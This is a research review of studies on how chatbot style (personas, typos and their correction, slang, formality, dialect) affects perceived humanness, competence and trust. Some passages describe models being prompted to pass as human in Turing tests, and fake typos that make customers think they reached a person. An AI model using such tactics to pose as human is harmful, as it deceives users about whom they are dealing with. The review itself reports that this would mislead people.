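Language models have since done much better than Goostman, also with a young persona. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an expanded version of experiments first released in 2025. In the original experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers took turns as interrogators and human witnesses. Each interrogator chatted with a human and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human.

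Some of the models got a prompt that told them to convince the interrogator they were human and gave them background information, such as recent news. Others got a longer prompt that also told them to behave like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time with this persona and 36% without it. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 56% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%.

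When interrogators explained their choices, 27% of the reasons concerned linguistic style, more than any other category. One wrote that a witness "had a typo". In an earlier public test with GPT-4, the share was 35%, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026). People don't always know why they made a decision, so these percentages may not measure how much style influenced them. Still, Khadpe's experiment gives some independent support. Most of the 13 participants who suspected the travel bot was human did so because a worker made a typo or took too long to reply.

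The 73% reflects which witness interrogators thought was human, not how competent they found the slangy persona. They didn't rate anyone's knowledge or follow anyone's advice. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some took ignorance as a sign of humanity. One interrogator chose a witness who "didn't know something that any AI should know", and verdicts based on a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing off their knowledge.

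A single error can make a persona seem more human but less competent, which can help it in a Turing test and harm it elsewhere. Suppose a witness in a Turing test can't name the capital of Mongolia. Many people can't, but a language model almost certainly can, so the interrogator has good reason to think the witness is human. If a chatbot fails the same question while helping a user with geography homework, the user should conclude that its other answers may be wrong too.

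The experiments also don't show how much of the improvement came from youth. The persona combined age, introversion, slang and internet culture, and Jones and Bergen chose it because it had done best among five prompts in an exploratory study. The main experiments did not include an older persona with a similarly casual style. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. If so, the prompt mainly showed the model how interrogators expect a human to sound in an online chat.

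### How long a first impression lasts

Users may stop caring how a chatbot writes once they have seen how well it performs. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) tested this by varying a chatbot's writing, though they were studying social roles and did not ask about age. They had 132 students in Shanghai invest virtual money in digital art on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi, which a researcher secretly operated. For half the students, Tobi was a friend who used casual language and said "I". For the others, it was a servant who used formal language, called them "master" and referred to itself as Tobi.

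In each of seven rounds, every student received 100 virtual coins and decided how many to invest on Tobi's advice. The researchers fixed the results in advance so that everyone lost coins in the fourth and sixth rounds. Students rated their trust in Tobi from 0 to 10 after each result.

Students at first invested more with the friend, averaging 76 coins in the first round and 82 in the second, compared with 66 and 69 for the servant. From the third round on, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Mou and colleagues write that the groups differed until the failures occurred, but the first failure came after students had made their fourth investment. Two successful rounds may have been enough for students to start judging Tobi by its results. Trust ratings were similar at the start, at 7.3 for the friend and 7.6 for the servant.

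After the first loss, trust in the friend fell by 1.5 points and trust in the servant by 2.6. This is the best evidence so far that people forgive a casual persona more readily, but it isn't strong. Mou and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The difference was one of nine comparisons they made (p = 0.021), but the two groups reduced their investments by similar amounts. In the abstract, the researchers also credit the friend with helping to repair trust, but when they tested this, they found no significant difference in ratings or investments. At the end, the students trusted the two versions about equally.

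The results of Tobi's advice affected trust ratings more than Tobi's manner did. Across both groups, the average rating rose from 7.4 to 8.2 over the first three rounds, dropped to 6.2 after the first loss, recovered to 7.3, and fell to 5.5 after the second loss. Students could see at once whether the advice had worked. Someone who asks a chatbot about a historical date or a legal deadline may not learn for months that the answer was wrong, so their first impression of the chatbot could last longer.

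A longer conversation doesn't necessarily help if it brings no such feedback. Jones and Bergen repeated their Turing test with 205 new participants and 15 minutes per game, and Llama 3.1 with the young persona still passed for the human 56% of the time. Online workers had judged it to be the human 65% of the time in the five-minute version, but that difference could easily be chance. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, scored 59%.

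There is less evidence about effects over weeks or months. Khadpe and colleagues cite a study of a mobile payment service in which users' initial expectations still affected their evaluations after weeks of use. The closest study of AI, *Tool or Social Actor?* (Klein and Utz, 2026), surveyed active users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. At any given time, whether people saw the AI as a tool or a social actor was related to how credible they found it, partly through how much they enjoyed using it and how intelligent it seemed.

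Klein and Utz then separated lasting differences between people from changes within the same person. They found no evidence that people who came to see the AI differently later found it more or less credible by those routes. The links at a single point in time may therefore mostly reflect differences between people. Someone who likes technology, for example, might find AI sociable, clever and believable all at once. The survey didn't vary a persona's style, and participants had formed their first impressions before it began, so it can't show how long those impressions last.

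Users can also act on a first impression in a way that prevents them from correcting it. Khadpe and colleagues cite interviews with people whose early attempts to use Siri, Apple's voice assistant, had failed, and who then used it only for simple tasks they were sure it could do. If Siri later got better at difficult tasks, these users would have been slow to notice. Similarly, users could avoid asking serious questions of a persona that sounds too young for them, and so not find out that it can answer them.

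## Typos and grammatical errors

Typos can make a writer seem younger, but readers also take them as signs of low ability and carelessness. *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) cites four studies of emails and essays in which people judged writers who made spelling and grammatical errors to be less competent, less trustworthy or weaker in mental capacity.

Typos and grammatical errors are harder to interpret in a chatbot's messages than in a person's. A chatbot doesn't type by hand, so the user has to decide whether an error comes from a weak system, a careless developer, a deliberate imitation of a person, or a real person at the other end.

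### How much trust each misspelling costs

*Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (Witchel, Jones and colleagues, 2022) measured how additional misspellings affect readers' trust in human writing. The researchers took nine short paragraphs about multiple sclerosis, written like posts on a health forum, and made versions of each with zero, two or five misspellings, such as "pisitive", "cognitiv" and "expsure". A hundred people in Britain each read one version of every paragraph and rated its trustworthiness on a slider, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The instructions did not mention spelling.

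Two misspellings lowered the rating by 5.9 points on average, and five lowered it by 13.6. The first two lowered it by about three points each, and the next three by about two and a half each. Readers apparently kept deducting points as misspellings accumulated, instead of dismissing the author at the first one. The most and least trusted paragraphs differed by 28.6 points, so five misspellings lowered the rating by nearly half as much as the largest difference in content did.

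The researchers deliberately chose a subject that most participants would know little about, which probably made spelling matter more. They repeated the experiment with 30 other people and asked how they had decided. Nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar, and only a fifth mentioned things they already knew.

Witchel and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters rated job applications and penalized ten errors no more than five. Five errors hurt an applicant about as much as having much less relevant work experience. Recruiters who spelled badly themselves were more lenient.

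*Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* (Witchel, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with 301 people that compared misspellings with words in capital letters, which many readers take as shouting. Five misspellings lowered trust ratings by 8.9 points, five capitalised words by 6.4, and both together by 14.3, slightly less than the sum. In the later experiment, five misspellings lowered ratings by 13.6 points. The margin of error for that figure (8.7 to 18.4) only just includes the earlier result, so the size of the penalty is known only roughly. Participants in both experiments rated how much they trusted a post, and nobody had to make a medical decision based on one.

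### Slips and gaps in knowledge

Someone who types "hte" almost certainly knows how to spell "the" and has made what researchers call a typographic error. Someone who writes "definately" in every message probably doesn't know the correct spelling, which researchers call an orthographic error. Witchel and colleagues describe two explanations for why misspellings reduce trust. Readers may think the writer lacks intelligence or education, or that the writer didn't care enough to get things right. Typographic errors should mainly suggest carelessness, and orthographic errors ignorance. Either could reasonably worry someone who wants medical advice, since a careless writer can get a dose wrong as easily as an ignorant one.

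It isn't clear whether typing slips or errors that suggest ignorance reduce trust more. In the 2022 experiment, the researchers used misspellings that imitated typing slips and avoided homonyms, such as "their" for "there", which often suggest that the writer doesn't know the rule. Readers may not be able to tell the two kinds apart reliably, since "cognitiv" could come from someone who missed a key or someone who never learned the word.

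### Typos that a chatbot leaves uncorrected

In an experiment by Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2019), typos made a chatbot seem less human. Participants put prepared questions to a "chatbot" operated by a researcher, and the replies varied in whether they contained typos and capitalised words. Because a person was writing the replies, the typos made participants' impressions less accurate. Bluvstein and colleagues add that the typos also made the respondent seem less intelligent and less socially attractive.

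*Is Making Mistakes Human?* (Bührke, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) tested typos in a customer-service setting. In the study, 228 people with an average age of 24.5 went through the steps of renting an electric bicycle with one of four German-speaking chatbots. Two were plain and gave prompts such as "Enter the date". The other two introduced themselves as Laura, used emoticons, paused as if typing and told users that Laura was not human. One chatbot of each kind made typos, such as the German equivalents of "Heloo" and "dat" for "date", and never corrected them.

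| Chatbot | Perceived humanness | Service quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no typos | 4.33 | 4.25 |
| Plain, typos | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| Laura, no typos | 6.50 | 5.41 |
| Laura, typos | 5.76 | 5.02 |

Typos lowered perceived humanness overall (p = 0.007). The drop was significant for Laura but not for the plain chatbot. Service quality ratings were also lower with typos, but not significantly. Laura's manner affected ratings much more than typos did, and Laura with typos still scored well above the plain chatbot without them.

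Some participants blamed the developer in their comments. One called typing errors "a sign of unprofessionalism", and another thought the chatbot wouldn't be ready for the public until the developer corrected the mistakes. Bührke and colleagues conclude that users see a chatbot's typos as the development team's failures and not as human behaviour. This conclusion rests on a handful of comments, but it seems plausible. When a friend texts "Heloo", the reader can blame only the friend, but a company could have checked its chatbot's greeting before anyone saw it. If users reason this way, typos could damage trust in the company without making the persona seem young or ignorant.

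### Typos that a chatbot corrects

People chatting online often correct a typo by sending the right word in a second message, marked with an asterisk. Bluvstein and colleagues tested whether this habit makes an online agent seem more human. Their seven experiments and pilot survey had 3,399 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 385 people chatted with "Angela", a simple program that asked them personal questions from a script. The researchers called Angela a "research agent" and didn't tell participants whether it was a person. For half of them, Angela typed "helo" and "talking", then corrected these to "help" and "taking". Participants then rated how human the agent seemed on four questions, including whether it would get a joke and whether it ever got tired. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.99 with the corrected typos and 3.27 without any. In another experiment, research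 assistants played Angela from a script, and the averages were 4.31 with the corrected typos and 3.58 without, so even a real person scored below the middle of the scale when they made no typos.

The effect was much larger in an experiment where about 300 people saw only a screenshot of an agent's greeting. An agent who wrote "esle" and corrected it to "else" scored 5.15, and one who made no error scored 2.73. Participants had little other information about the agent, so this difference probably overstates the effect of one corrected typo in a long conversation.

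A further experiment with 518 people added an agent that left its typos uncorrected:

- corrected typos: 4.07
- uncorrected typos: 3.50
- no typos: 3.45

The typos alone made almost no difference. Of the people who saw uncorrected typos, 38% didn't correctly report them afterwards, but the results were the same when the researchers left out everyone who failed this check. Bluvstein and colleagues argue that a correction makes an agent seem to pay attention to what it writes and care what others think of it, and that people don't expect either from a machine.

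People who saw the screenshot with the corrected typo also expected the agent to be more helpful (5.12 against 4.02). In the live chat with Angela, the difference was small and not significant (4.91 against 4.70), perhaps because Angela asked questions and didn't solve any problems. In their abstract, the researchers write that corrected typos also made agents seem more helpful than uncorrected ones, but they don't report an experiment that compares the two on helpfulness. The nearest measure comes from an experiment with 391 students, who rated whether Angela could help them with future problems and whether they would use the agent. Their ratings hardly differed whether Angela corrected its typos, left them uncorrected or made none.

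An agent can seem more helpful without seeming more competent. The web appendix to *Imperfectly Human* reports competence ratings from five experiments. Corrected typos made no significant difference in three, raised perceived competence slightly in one (4.30 against 4.07) and lowered it in another. Participants did notice the errors. In the one experiment that measured how careless and error-prone the agent seemed, a corrected typo raised the rating from 2.21 to 3.84. They seem to have thought that a competent person can make a typo.

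The experiment in which competence fell used different errors. Instead of "helo" or "esle", Angela told students it was nice to "meat" them and asked whether anyone had ever accused them of "plajiarisim". These look more like gaps in knowledge than slips. The students rated Angela's competence at 2.95 when it corrected the errors and 3.28 when it made none. (The appendix gives p = 0.08 for this difference, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to about 0.008, so a zero is probably missing.)

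This is weak evidence that orthographic errors harm perceived competence more than slips do. The students also chatted by clicking buttons and answered questions about cheating, so they may have been harder to please for other reasons. When Angela left the same errors uncorrected, its competence rating (3.07) was not significantly lower than when it made no errors, which is hard to explain if the errors made it look ignorant.

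The pilot survey suggests that people don't expect corrected typos to help. The 403 respondents imagined a customer-service agent and expected customers to be less willing to deal with one who made and corrected typos (3.80) than with one who made none (5.76). But people who saw the screenshot were more interested in working with the agent again if it had corrected a typo (4.66 against 3.72). The survey described an agent who made several typos, while the screenshot showed only one, so respondents may have been right to expect that several would annoy customers.

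### Why the experiments disagree

Whether the chatbot corrected its typos explains much of the conflict between these experiments. Corrected typos produced all the clear gains in perceived humanness, and none of the experiments found that uncorrected typos significantly increased it. Correction can't explain all of the conflict, because uncorrected typos made Laura seem less human but made almost no difference to how human Angela seemed.

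Part of that remaining difference may come from the questionnaires. Bührke and colleagues based their humanness score on four statements, only one of which was about whether the chatbot seemed human-like. The others were about whether it seemed competent, conscientious and committed to the user's questions. A user who thought typos were careless but very human would have rated Laura lower on conscientiousness, which would have lowered the humanness score. Bluvstein and colleagues measured humanness and competence separately, and their humanness results were the same when they used only the most direct question.

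Laura also made more errors than Angela. She misspelled words throughout the booking, while Angela made two typos at the start of the conversation and none afterwards. If readers rate a writer lower for each error, as they did with the posts about multiple sclerosis, they should rate a chatbot that keeps misspelling words lower than one that makes only two typos.

Users of the bicycle service also knew they were dealing with a chatbot, while most of Angela's users had to guess. To test how much this matters, Bluvstein and colleagues recruited 386 people and told some that Angela was an AI chatbot, some that Angela was a new employee, and the rest neither. Everyone then watched Angela's greeting appear line by line.

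| What participants were told | Humanness, no typo | Humanness, corrected typo |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 |
| Nothing | 3.14 | 4.97 |
| Human employee | 3.78 | 5.30 |

The corrected typo made the agent seem more human in all three groups, but the effect was less than half as large when people knew the agent was a chatbot as when they didn't know its identity. A known chatbot with a corrected typo still seemed less human than a known employee without one. The corrected typo also made the agent seem significantly warmer to people who were told it was human or told nothing, but not to people who knew it was a chatbot (4.68 against 4.60).

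Bluvstein and colleagues found no sign that the typo's effect on expected helpfulness depended on what participants had been told. Across all three groups, the corrected typo raised expected helpfulness from 4.10 to 4.59. This increase was smaller than the gap between a known chatbot (3.61) and a known employee (4.85), so people who can't tell which they are talking to may expect more help after a typo partly because they think they have reached a person. A company that used typos for this purpose would be misleading its customers, and the researchers warn against it.

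None of these experiments showed both corrected and uncorrected typos to people who knew they were dealing with a machine. Most chatbot users do know this, so a company that wants to know how typos affect them would have to run that experiment.

### Bad grammar and bad performance in a robot

The experiments so far varied the agents' spelling but not the quality of their work. *What Am I?* (Ali, Green and Iqbal, 2024) varied both, but with a speaking robot instead of a text chatbot. Sixty adults who spoke only English each played three rounds of a guessing game with NAO, a small humanoid robot. NAO described an animal, and the participant named it using a printed list of animals and their characteristics.

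For half the participants, the robot made grammatical errors that are common among non-native speakers, such as "What I am?" and missing articles. For half of each group, it failed at the game by rejecting the participant's correct answer and naming the wrong animal. Each of the four resulting groups had 15 people. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the robot from 1 to 5.

| Robot | Intelligence | Reliability |
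|---|---|---|
| Good grammar, right answers | 4.07 | 3.87 |
| Good grammar, wrong answers | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| Bad grammar, right answers | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| Bad grammar, wrong answers | 1.93 | 1.73 |

The robot with bad grammar and wrong answers scored significantly lower on perceived intelligence and reliability than each of the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. Ali and colleagues conclude that language and performance both affect how intelligent and reliable a robot seems, which is a fair reading of the averages. Overall, bad grammar lowered perceived intelligence by about 1.0 point and reliability by 0.8, while wrong answers lowered perceived intelligence by about 1.1 points and reliability by 1.3.

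Bad grammar lowered the robot's reliability rating by only 0.14 points when its answers were right, but by 1.47 when they were wrong. Participants may have ignored bad grammar when the robot answered correctly and taken it as further evidence of a fault when it didn't. With 15 people in each group, though, the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.09 for that difference.

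The reliability ratings were also strangely divided. If participants gave whole-number ratings, the published figures imply that, of the 15 people who met the robot with good grammar and right answers, four gave it the lowest score for reliability and ten gave it the highest. Those four may have misread the scale, or the robot may have had trouble recognizing their speech.

Participants could easily spot wrong answers in this game because they had the animals' characteristics in front of them. Even so, they rated a robot with good grammar and wrong answers about as intelligent as one with bad grammar and right answers (3.27 and 3.40). Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject can notice bad grammar but not wrong answers, so grammar might affect their judgement more than it did here.

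The grammatical errors may also have counted against the robot more than typos would have. Ali and colleagues cite research in which native speakers judged non-native speakers to be less intelligent and less trustworthy. Participants could have read "What I am?" as a non-native speaker's mistake and judged the robot accordingly, whereas "helo" looks like a slip. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants reacted to the mistakes themselves or to the kind of person who typically makes them.

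### Now that users expect correct spelling

The chatbots in most of these experiments followed scripts, and their users had little reason to expect perfect spelling from a machine. Language models seldom misspell words unless someone tells them to. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that in group chats between people and several models, the models generally made fewer spelling errors than the people. One model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, came close to the human error rate, so people can't identify every model by its clean spelling.

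Readers haven't always associated grammatical errors with human writers. *Our Heuristics to Spot AI-Generated Content are Useless*, a blog post by scientistmom1, describes an earlier experiment in which people took grammatical problems as a sign that AI had written a profile, although the human-written profiles contained more of them. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who believed that AI writes grammatically correct text were better at telling AI texts from human ones than people who didn't, at least among those who got no feedback on their guesses. Some interrogators in recent Turing tests also treated a typo as a reason to think a witness was human.

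AI writing could change what a typo suggests about a human writer. *Does a typo prove you're human?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Nicole Ellison, an expert on online communication at the University of Michigan, found in earlier research that people saw typos as a bad sign, especially in online dating. Ellison now thinks a typo may have the opposite meaning. "A typo maybe signals that you actually do care", she says in *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?* (Hindi, 2026), because it suggests that you took the time to write the message yourself. *People Are Loading Their Writing With Typos to Prove They're Not AI* (Vermes) summarises an article in The Atlantic that makes a similar argument.

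These are opinions, not experimental results, and the change may be limited to readers who already suspect AI. The University of Michigan describes two experiments with more than 1,300 people in the United States that found most people don't consider that a personal message might be AI-generated. Readers who never suspected AI don't need a typo to reassure them that a person wrote the message, and they may still find the typo sloppy.

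Typos also stop being good evidence of a human writer once people start faking them. Suppose 30% of people's messages and 3% of a model's contain a misspelling. A reader who starts out thinking a person and the model are equally likely to have written a message should think the person ten times as likely after seeing a misspelling. If the model's operator has it misspell as often as people do, the reader should still think the two equally likely after seeing one.

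A chatbot that users know is a chatbot can't gain much from seeming to have a human author. It might still seem more thoughtful if users can watch it revise its answers, and Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, tried this with GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. They built three versions:

- Blue replied without any simulated typing behaviour.
- Green typed with pauses, as if hesitating.
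- Red paused and also edited its text as it went, by fixing typos, deleting words or swapping them for synonyms.

Participants chatted about hobbies with all three in turn. The researchers called each one a "partner" and did not say whether it was a person.

Red got the highest average rating for human-likeness, at 2.9 out of 5, followed by Blue at 2.5 and Green at 1.7. Red also scored higher than Blue on competence, 3.8 to 3.5. Six people liked Red best, three chose Blue and two chose Green. The differences between Red and Blue were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the analysis included only 11 of the 20 people recruited.

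The content of the replies may have mattered as much as the typing. The model wrote new replies in each conversation, and several participants complained that Green repeated itself or misunderstood them, which pauses alone wouldn't cause. Red's edits also went well beyond typos, so its slight lead over Blue can't be attributed specifically to corrected misspellings.

Some participants found the edits endearing. One said Red made mistakes much like a human would. But another said Red seemed to be trying to mimic human behaviour, which felt somewhat "creepy". A third advised hiding the corrections because they looked like a language model's intermediate output.

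## Slang, dialect and formality

Slang, dialect and informal grammar are out of place only in some messages, whereas a misspelling such as "recieve" is a mistake in any message. Most readers would accept "gonna" in a text from a friend but be surprised to see it in a letter from a bank. When a chatbot uses such language, readers can judge both whether it suits the occasion and what sort of writer would use it.

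The most formal version of a persona does not always do best. *Chatbots language design* (Chaves, Egbert and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Elsholz and colleagues that compared a chatbot writing modern English with one writing Shakespearean English. Users found the modern chatbot easier to use and the Shakespearean one more fun. Which style they prefer presumably depends on whether they want to get something done, such as rebooking a cancelled flight, or just pass the time.

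Researchers disagree about how closely a chatbot's language has to fit the service it provides. Chaves and Gerosa cite earlier work concluding that the language need only be "mildly appropriate to the service the chatbot provides", as long as users understand the answers. They think fit matters more than that, mainly because of an experiment with tourist information.

### Tourist information in two registers

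For that experiment, Chaves and colleagues needed pairs of answers that gave the same information in different registers. They hired three experienced employees of the visitor centre in Flagstaff, Arizona, to answer tourists' questions through Facebook Messenger, and collected about 540 questions and answers. For a contrasting register, they took 999 tourism conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of dialogues from websites for learners of English. These conversations were scripted and imitated people talking face to face.

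A program counted various grammatical features in each collection. The dialogues for learners contained more contractions, more "I" and "you", and more verbs such as "think" and "believe". The employees used more nouns, adjectives and prepositions. The researchers then rewrote the employees' answers until most of these features were about as common as in DailyDialog. For example, they changed "There are $2 off coupons inside the visitor center behind the desk" to "The visitor center has $2 off coupons you can get".

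Neither register was consistently more formal. The rewritten answers were chattier but also contained more linking words such as "however", and the two original collections did not differ significantly on the program's overall measure of formality.

The researchers told 178 people that a chatbot would give the answers. Each person read 27 questions with both versions of the answer and chose which was more appropriate, more credible or better overall. They generally preferred the employees' original wording. One would expect this if readers care about fit, since the employees had written for this situation.

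However, the rewriting may also have made the answers slightly worse. In an earlier check, 88 other people rated answers for naturalness, completeness, meaning and quality of writing. About 83% of the ratings were positive for the originals and 77% for the rewritten versions. None of the four differences was significant, though naturalness came close (p = 0.06). The quality gap may have been wider in the main experiment, which used the 54 answers that the rewriting had changed most instead of a random sample. The rewritten coupon answer also leaves out the desk, and a tourist who wanted the discount could prefer the original for that reason alone.

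Chaves and colleagues also conclude that grammatical features predicted people's choices better than differences between the people did. This is harder to accept because, with only 54 pairs of answers and about two dozen features, a statistical model can predict which answers were popular without identifying why. The researchers tested the model on new choices, but these were between the same pairs of answers. For features that the rewriting had added, such as contractions, the preferences they describe are also the opposite of what their equation implies. The general preference for the employees' wording is therefore better supported than any advice about particular kinds of words.

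### Informal customer service

Companies often give customer-service chatbots an informal style to seem friendly. Liebrecht, Sander and van Hooijdonk (2020), in *Too Informal?*, tested this with 122 people with an average age of 26. Each person used a chatbot for three tasks, such as ordering furniture or changing an order. The informal chatbot used emoticons, contractions, "woohoo", "awesome" and several question marks in a row, and the formal chatbot used none of these. Some people dealt with a well-known furniture brand and the others with an invented shop, Interiordreams.com.

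Informal language increased social presence, the feeling of being in contact with another person, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. Yet people rated the brand and the quality of the interaction about the same with either style.

Liebrecht and colleagues emphasise an indirect benefit of informal language. People who felt more social presence rated the interaction more highly, and the researchers estimate that informal language raised the rating by 0.22 points in this way. After they accounted for social presence, informal language lowered the rating by 0.48 points. The net effect of −0.26 was not significantly different from zero. The informal chatbot may have gained from seeming more human and lost for some other reason, perhaps because users find words like "woohoo" tiresome when they are trying to change an order. The calculation assumes that social presence caused the higher ratings,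 but people who enjoyed the conversation might simply have given higher scores to everything.

Liebrecht and colleagues chose the brands to test whether familiarity with a brand affects how appropriate an informal style seems. In 2017, Gretry and colleagues had found that people thought informal messages from human customer-service staff were appropriate only for brands they knew. Liebrecht and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind and suggest that customers don't assign different social roles, such as friend or stranger, to chatbots.

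However, their figures point in the same direction as Gretry's. They imply that informal language lowered perceived appropriateness by about half a point for the unknown shop and by less than a tenth of a point for the known brand. Only about 30 people used each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. It is therefore weak evidence that people drop their usual social expectations with a chatbot.

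Cox and Ooi (2022) measured perceived competence, which the furniture experiment did not, and found that a formal chatbot seemed more competent than an informal one when it asked people for sensitive health information. People are used to formal questions from clinics, so this could be another case of readers preferring language that fits the setting. Formality could also signal competence more generally. Separating the two explanations would require the same comparison in a casual setting.

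Informal language doesn't always make a speaker seem young. *Like My Aunt Dorothy* (2024), a study of voice assistants by Chin, Desai and colleagues, found that older adults likened a formal assistant to professionals such as librarians and teachers, and an informal one to people close to them, such as relatives. An aunt may be the same age as a librarian and have equally sound judgement, but people go to them with different questions. A persona that uses relaxed but standard language might therefore seem familiar without seeming immature, although the participants judged speech, not text.

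### Sympathy and friendliness

A chatbot can also become less formal by showing sympathy. *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages* (Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer, 2024) tested whether this changes how competent it seems. In the study, 168 people read nine German posts in the style of Twitter, each with a reply from a "social bot". In one post, someone complained that a new graphics card was making an unbearable noise. The plain reply explained that some cards whine under heavy load and that this is harmless. A second version began "Oh no! I'm sorry to hear that", a third began by repeating the complaint as a question, and a fourth did both. Each person saw only one kind of reply.

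| Replies | Warmth | Competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 2.29 | 5.45 | 4.99 |
| Social remarks added | 3.84 | 5.43 | 4.97 |
| User's point repeated | 2.63 | 5.15 | 4.77 |
| Both | 3.57 | 5.10 | 4.52 |

On these seven-point scales, the social remarks raised perceived warmth by about a point and a half but barely changed perceived competence or trust. Heppner and colleagues suggest that competence and trust barely changed because the bots had no real task to perform. That seems right, since every version gave the same facts and nobody had an actual graphics card to fix.

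Heppner and colleagues also conclude that repeating the user's point had no effect on competence or trust. This is less certain, because their test compared all four versions at once, which can hide a difference that depends on only one kind of change. When the versions with repetition are grouped and compared with those without it, competence and trust are both about 0.3 points lower with repetition, and the published averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.02 for each. They did not plan this comparison, so it is only a hint, but they do acknowledge that the repetitions may have seemed mechanical.

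Friendliness might also help users do better at a task. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine arriving in a foreign capital without their phone or documents. They had eight minutes to find their embassy on a map. NAVI, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave 312 of them directions in either a friendly or a direct style. Another 158 people followed written steps without a chatbot.

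The friendly version led 76% of its users to the right building, compared with 62% for the direct version (p = 0.01). Its users were also more satisfied with the conversation, scoring it 101.9 on average against 95.9.

Both versions of NAVI followed the same route, but the friendly one also repeated directions when users seemed confused and sometimes added tips about landmarks, while the direct one did not offer clarifications unprompted. Derner and colleagues write that the versions differed only in style, but repeating a direction helps a user who has missed a turn, whatever the tone. Some or all of the improvement could therefore have come from this extra help.

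Derner and colleagues report in their abstract that the friendly style improved success only among women. Women's odds of finding the embassy were nearly three times as high with the friendly version (p = 0.004), while men's were about a third higher, which was not significant. These results don't establish that the style affects women and men differently, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other can easily arise when the true effect is the same in both. A direct test of the difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.14). Derner and colleagues call the separate results for women and men exploratory.

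People who followed the written steps were better at finding the embassy than users of either NAVI chatbot. The researchers never told users whether they had found the right building, and users' satisfaction was not significantly related to whether they had. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others but less successful.

The experiment did not measure how competent or trustworthy NAVI seemed. If its tone helped people find the embassy, it may have done so by leading them to ask more questions or keep trying for longer, without improving their opinion of its abilities.

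### African American English and Queer slang

Formality and friendliness depend mostly on the occasion, while a sociolect also suggests who the writer is. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested two sociolects on people who use them. The study recruited 498 speakers of African American English, a variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans, and 487 speakers of Queer slang, which is used by LGBTQ+ people and owes much to drag culture. All said they understood their sociolect well and used it often.

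Participants watched two videos of less than a minute each, one of people passing basketballs and one of a card trick. After each video, they got ten questions about details that few people would have noticed, such as the number of bounce passes or the colour of a woman's watch. Each question came with the beginning of a language model's response, which broke off just before the answer. Participants could choose to rely on the model or work out the answer themselves. The researchers told them they would gain a point for relying on the model when it was right and lose one for relying on it when it was wrong, but never counted the points.

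One agent wrote standard American English and the other wrote the participant's own sociolect. Each participant used both agents, one per video, in varying order. The researchers scripted the suggestions in advance with GPT-4. For example, "Of course, I think it's…" became "Fa sho, I feel like it's…" in African American English, and "Hi there, I'm somewhat confident it's…" became "Hi diva, I'm somewhat confident it's…" in Queer slang.

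| | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted from the standard-English agent | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Suggestions accepted from the sociolect agent | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Preferred the standard-English agent | 70% | About 50% |

These figures come from the 399 African American English speakers and 406 Queer slang speakers who said afterwards that one agent had definitely used the sociolect and the other had not used it at all. The researchers excluded the other participants from the statistical tests.

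Speakers of African American English relied slightly more on the standard-English agent (p = 0.03). The difference between the averages was about an eighth of the typical spread between people (d = 0.12). They accepted about one extra suggestion from the standard-English agent for every three people who used it. They also trusted it more (d = 0.19), were more satisfied with it and found it less frustrating. They did not feel more social presence with either agent.

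Speakers of Queer slang showed no significant difference in reliance (p = 0.09) or trust between the slang and standard English agents, although the paper's abstract says that both groups relied more on the standard English agent. The Queer slang speakers found the slang agent more frustrating but felt a stronger sense of social presence with it.

The two groups differed much more in their opinions than in their behaviour. The standard-English agent's lead in accepted suggestions was similar in both groups, at 3.5 percentage points among African American English speakers and 2.5 points among Queer slang speakers. Only the African American English speakers trusted it more, and 70% of them preferred it, compared with about half of the Queer slang speakers. Trust also predicted reliance only weakly. Among African American English speakers, the correlation was 0.26 for the agent that used their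 dialect and 0.33 for the standard-English agent, so trust accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation in reliance.

### Reasons for distrusting the dialect agent

Some participants said they preferred the agent that seemed more capable. One said that the standard-English agent "sounds like an intelligent being" and that the dialect agent didn't seem to know "how to speak proper English". The researchers labelled 13 of the 498 comments from African American English speakers as calling the dialect agent "unserious" and 8 as calling its language "improper". They labelled 27 comments as calling the standard-English agent reliable, compared with 10 for the dialect agent.

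Others objected to a machine using the dialect at all. One participant disliked the idea, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Another said that the dialect agent "sounds like a joke and not natural", while a third thought the standard-English agent sounded like "an actual AI". These people may have thought both agents equally able but still found one mocking or out of place. Basoah and colleagues suggest that the agent seemed to claim an identity it could not have. The lower trust is therefore not purely a judgement of competence, which the questionnaire didn't measure directly.

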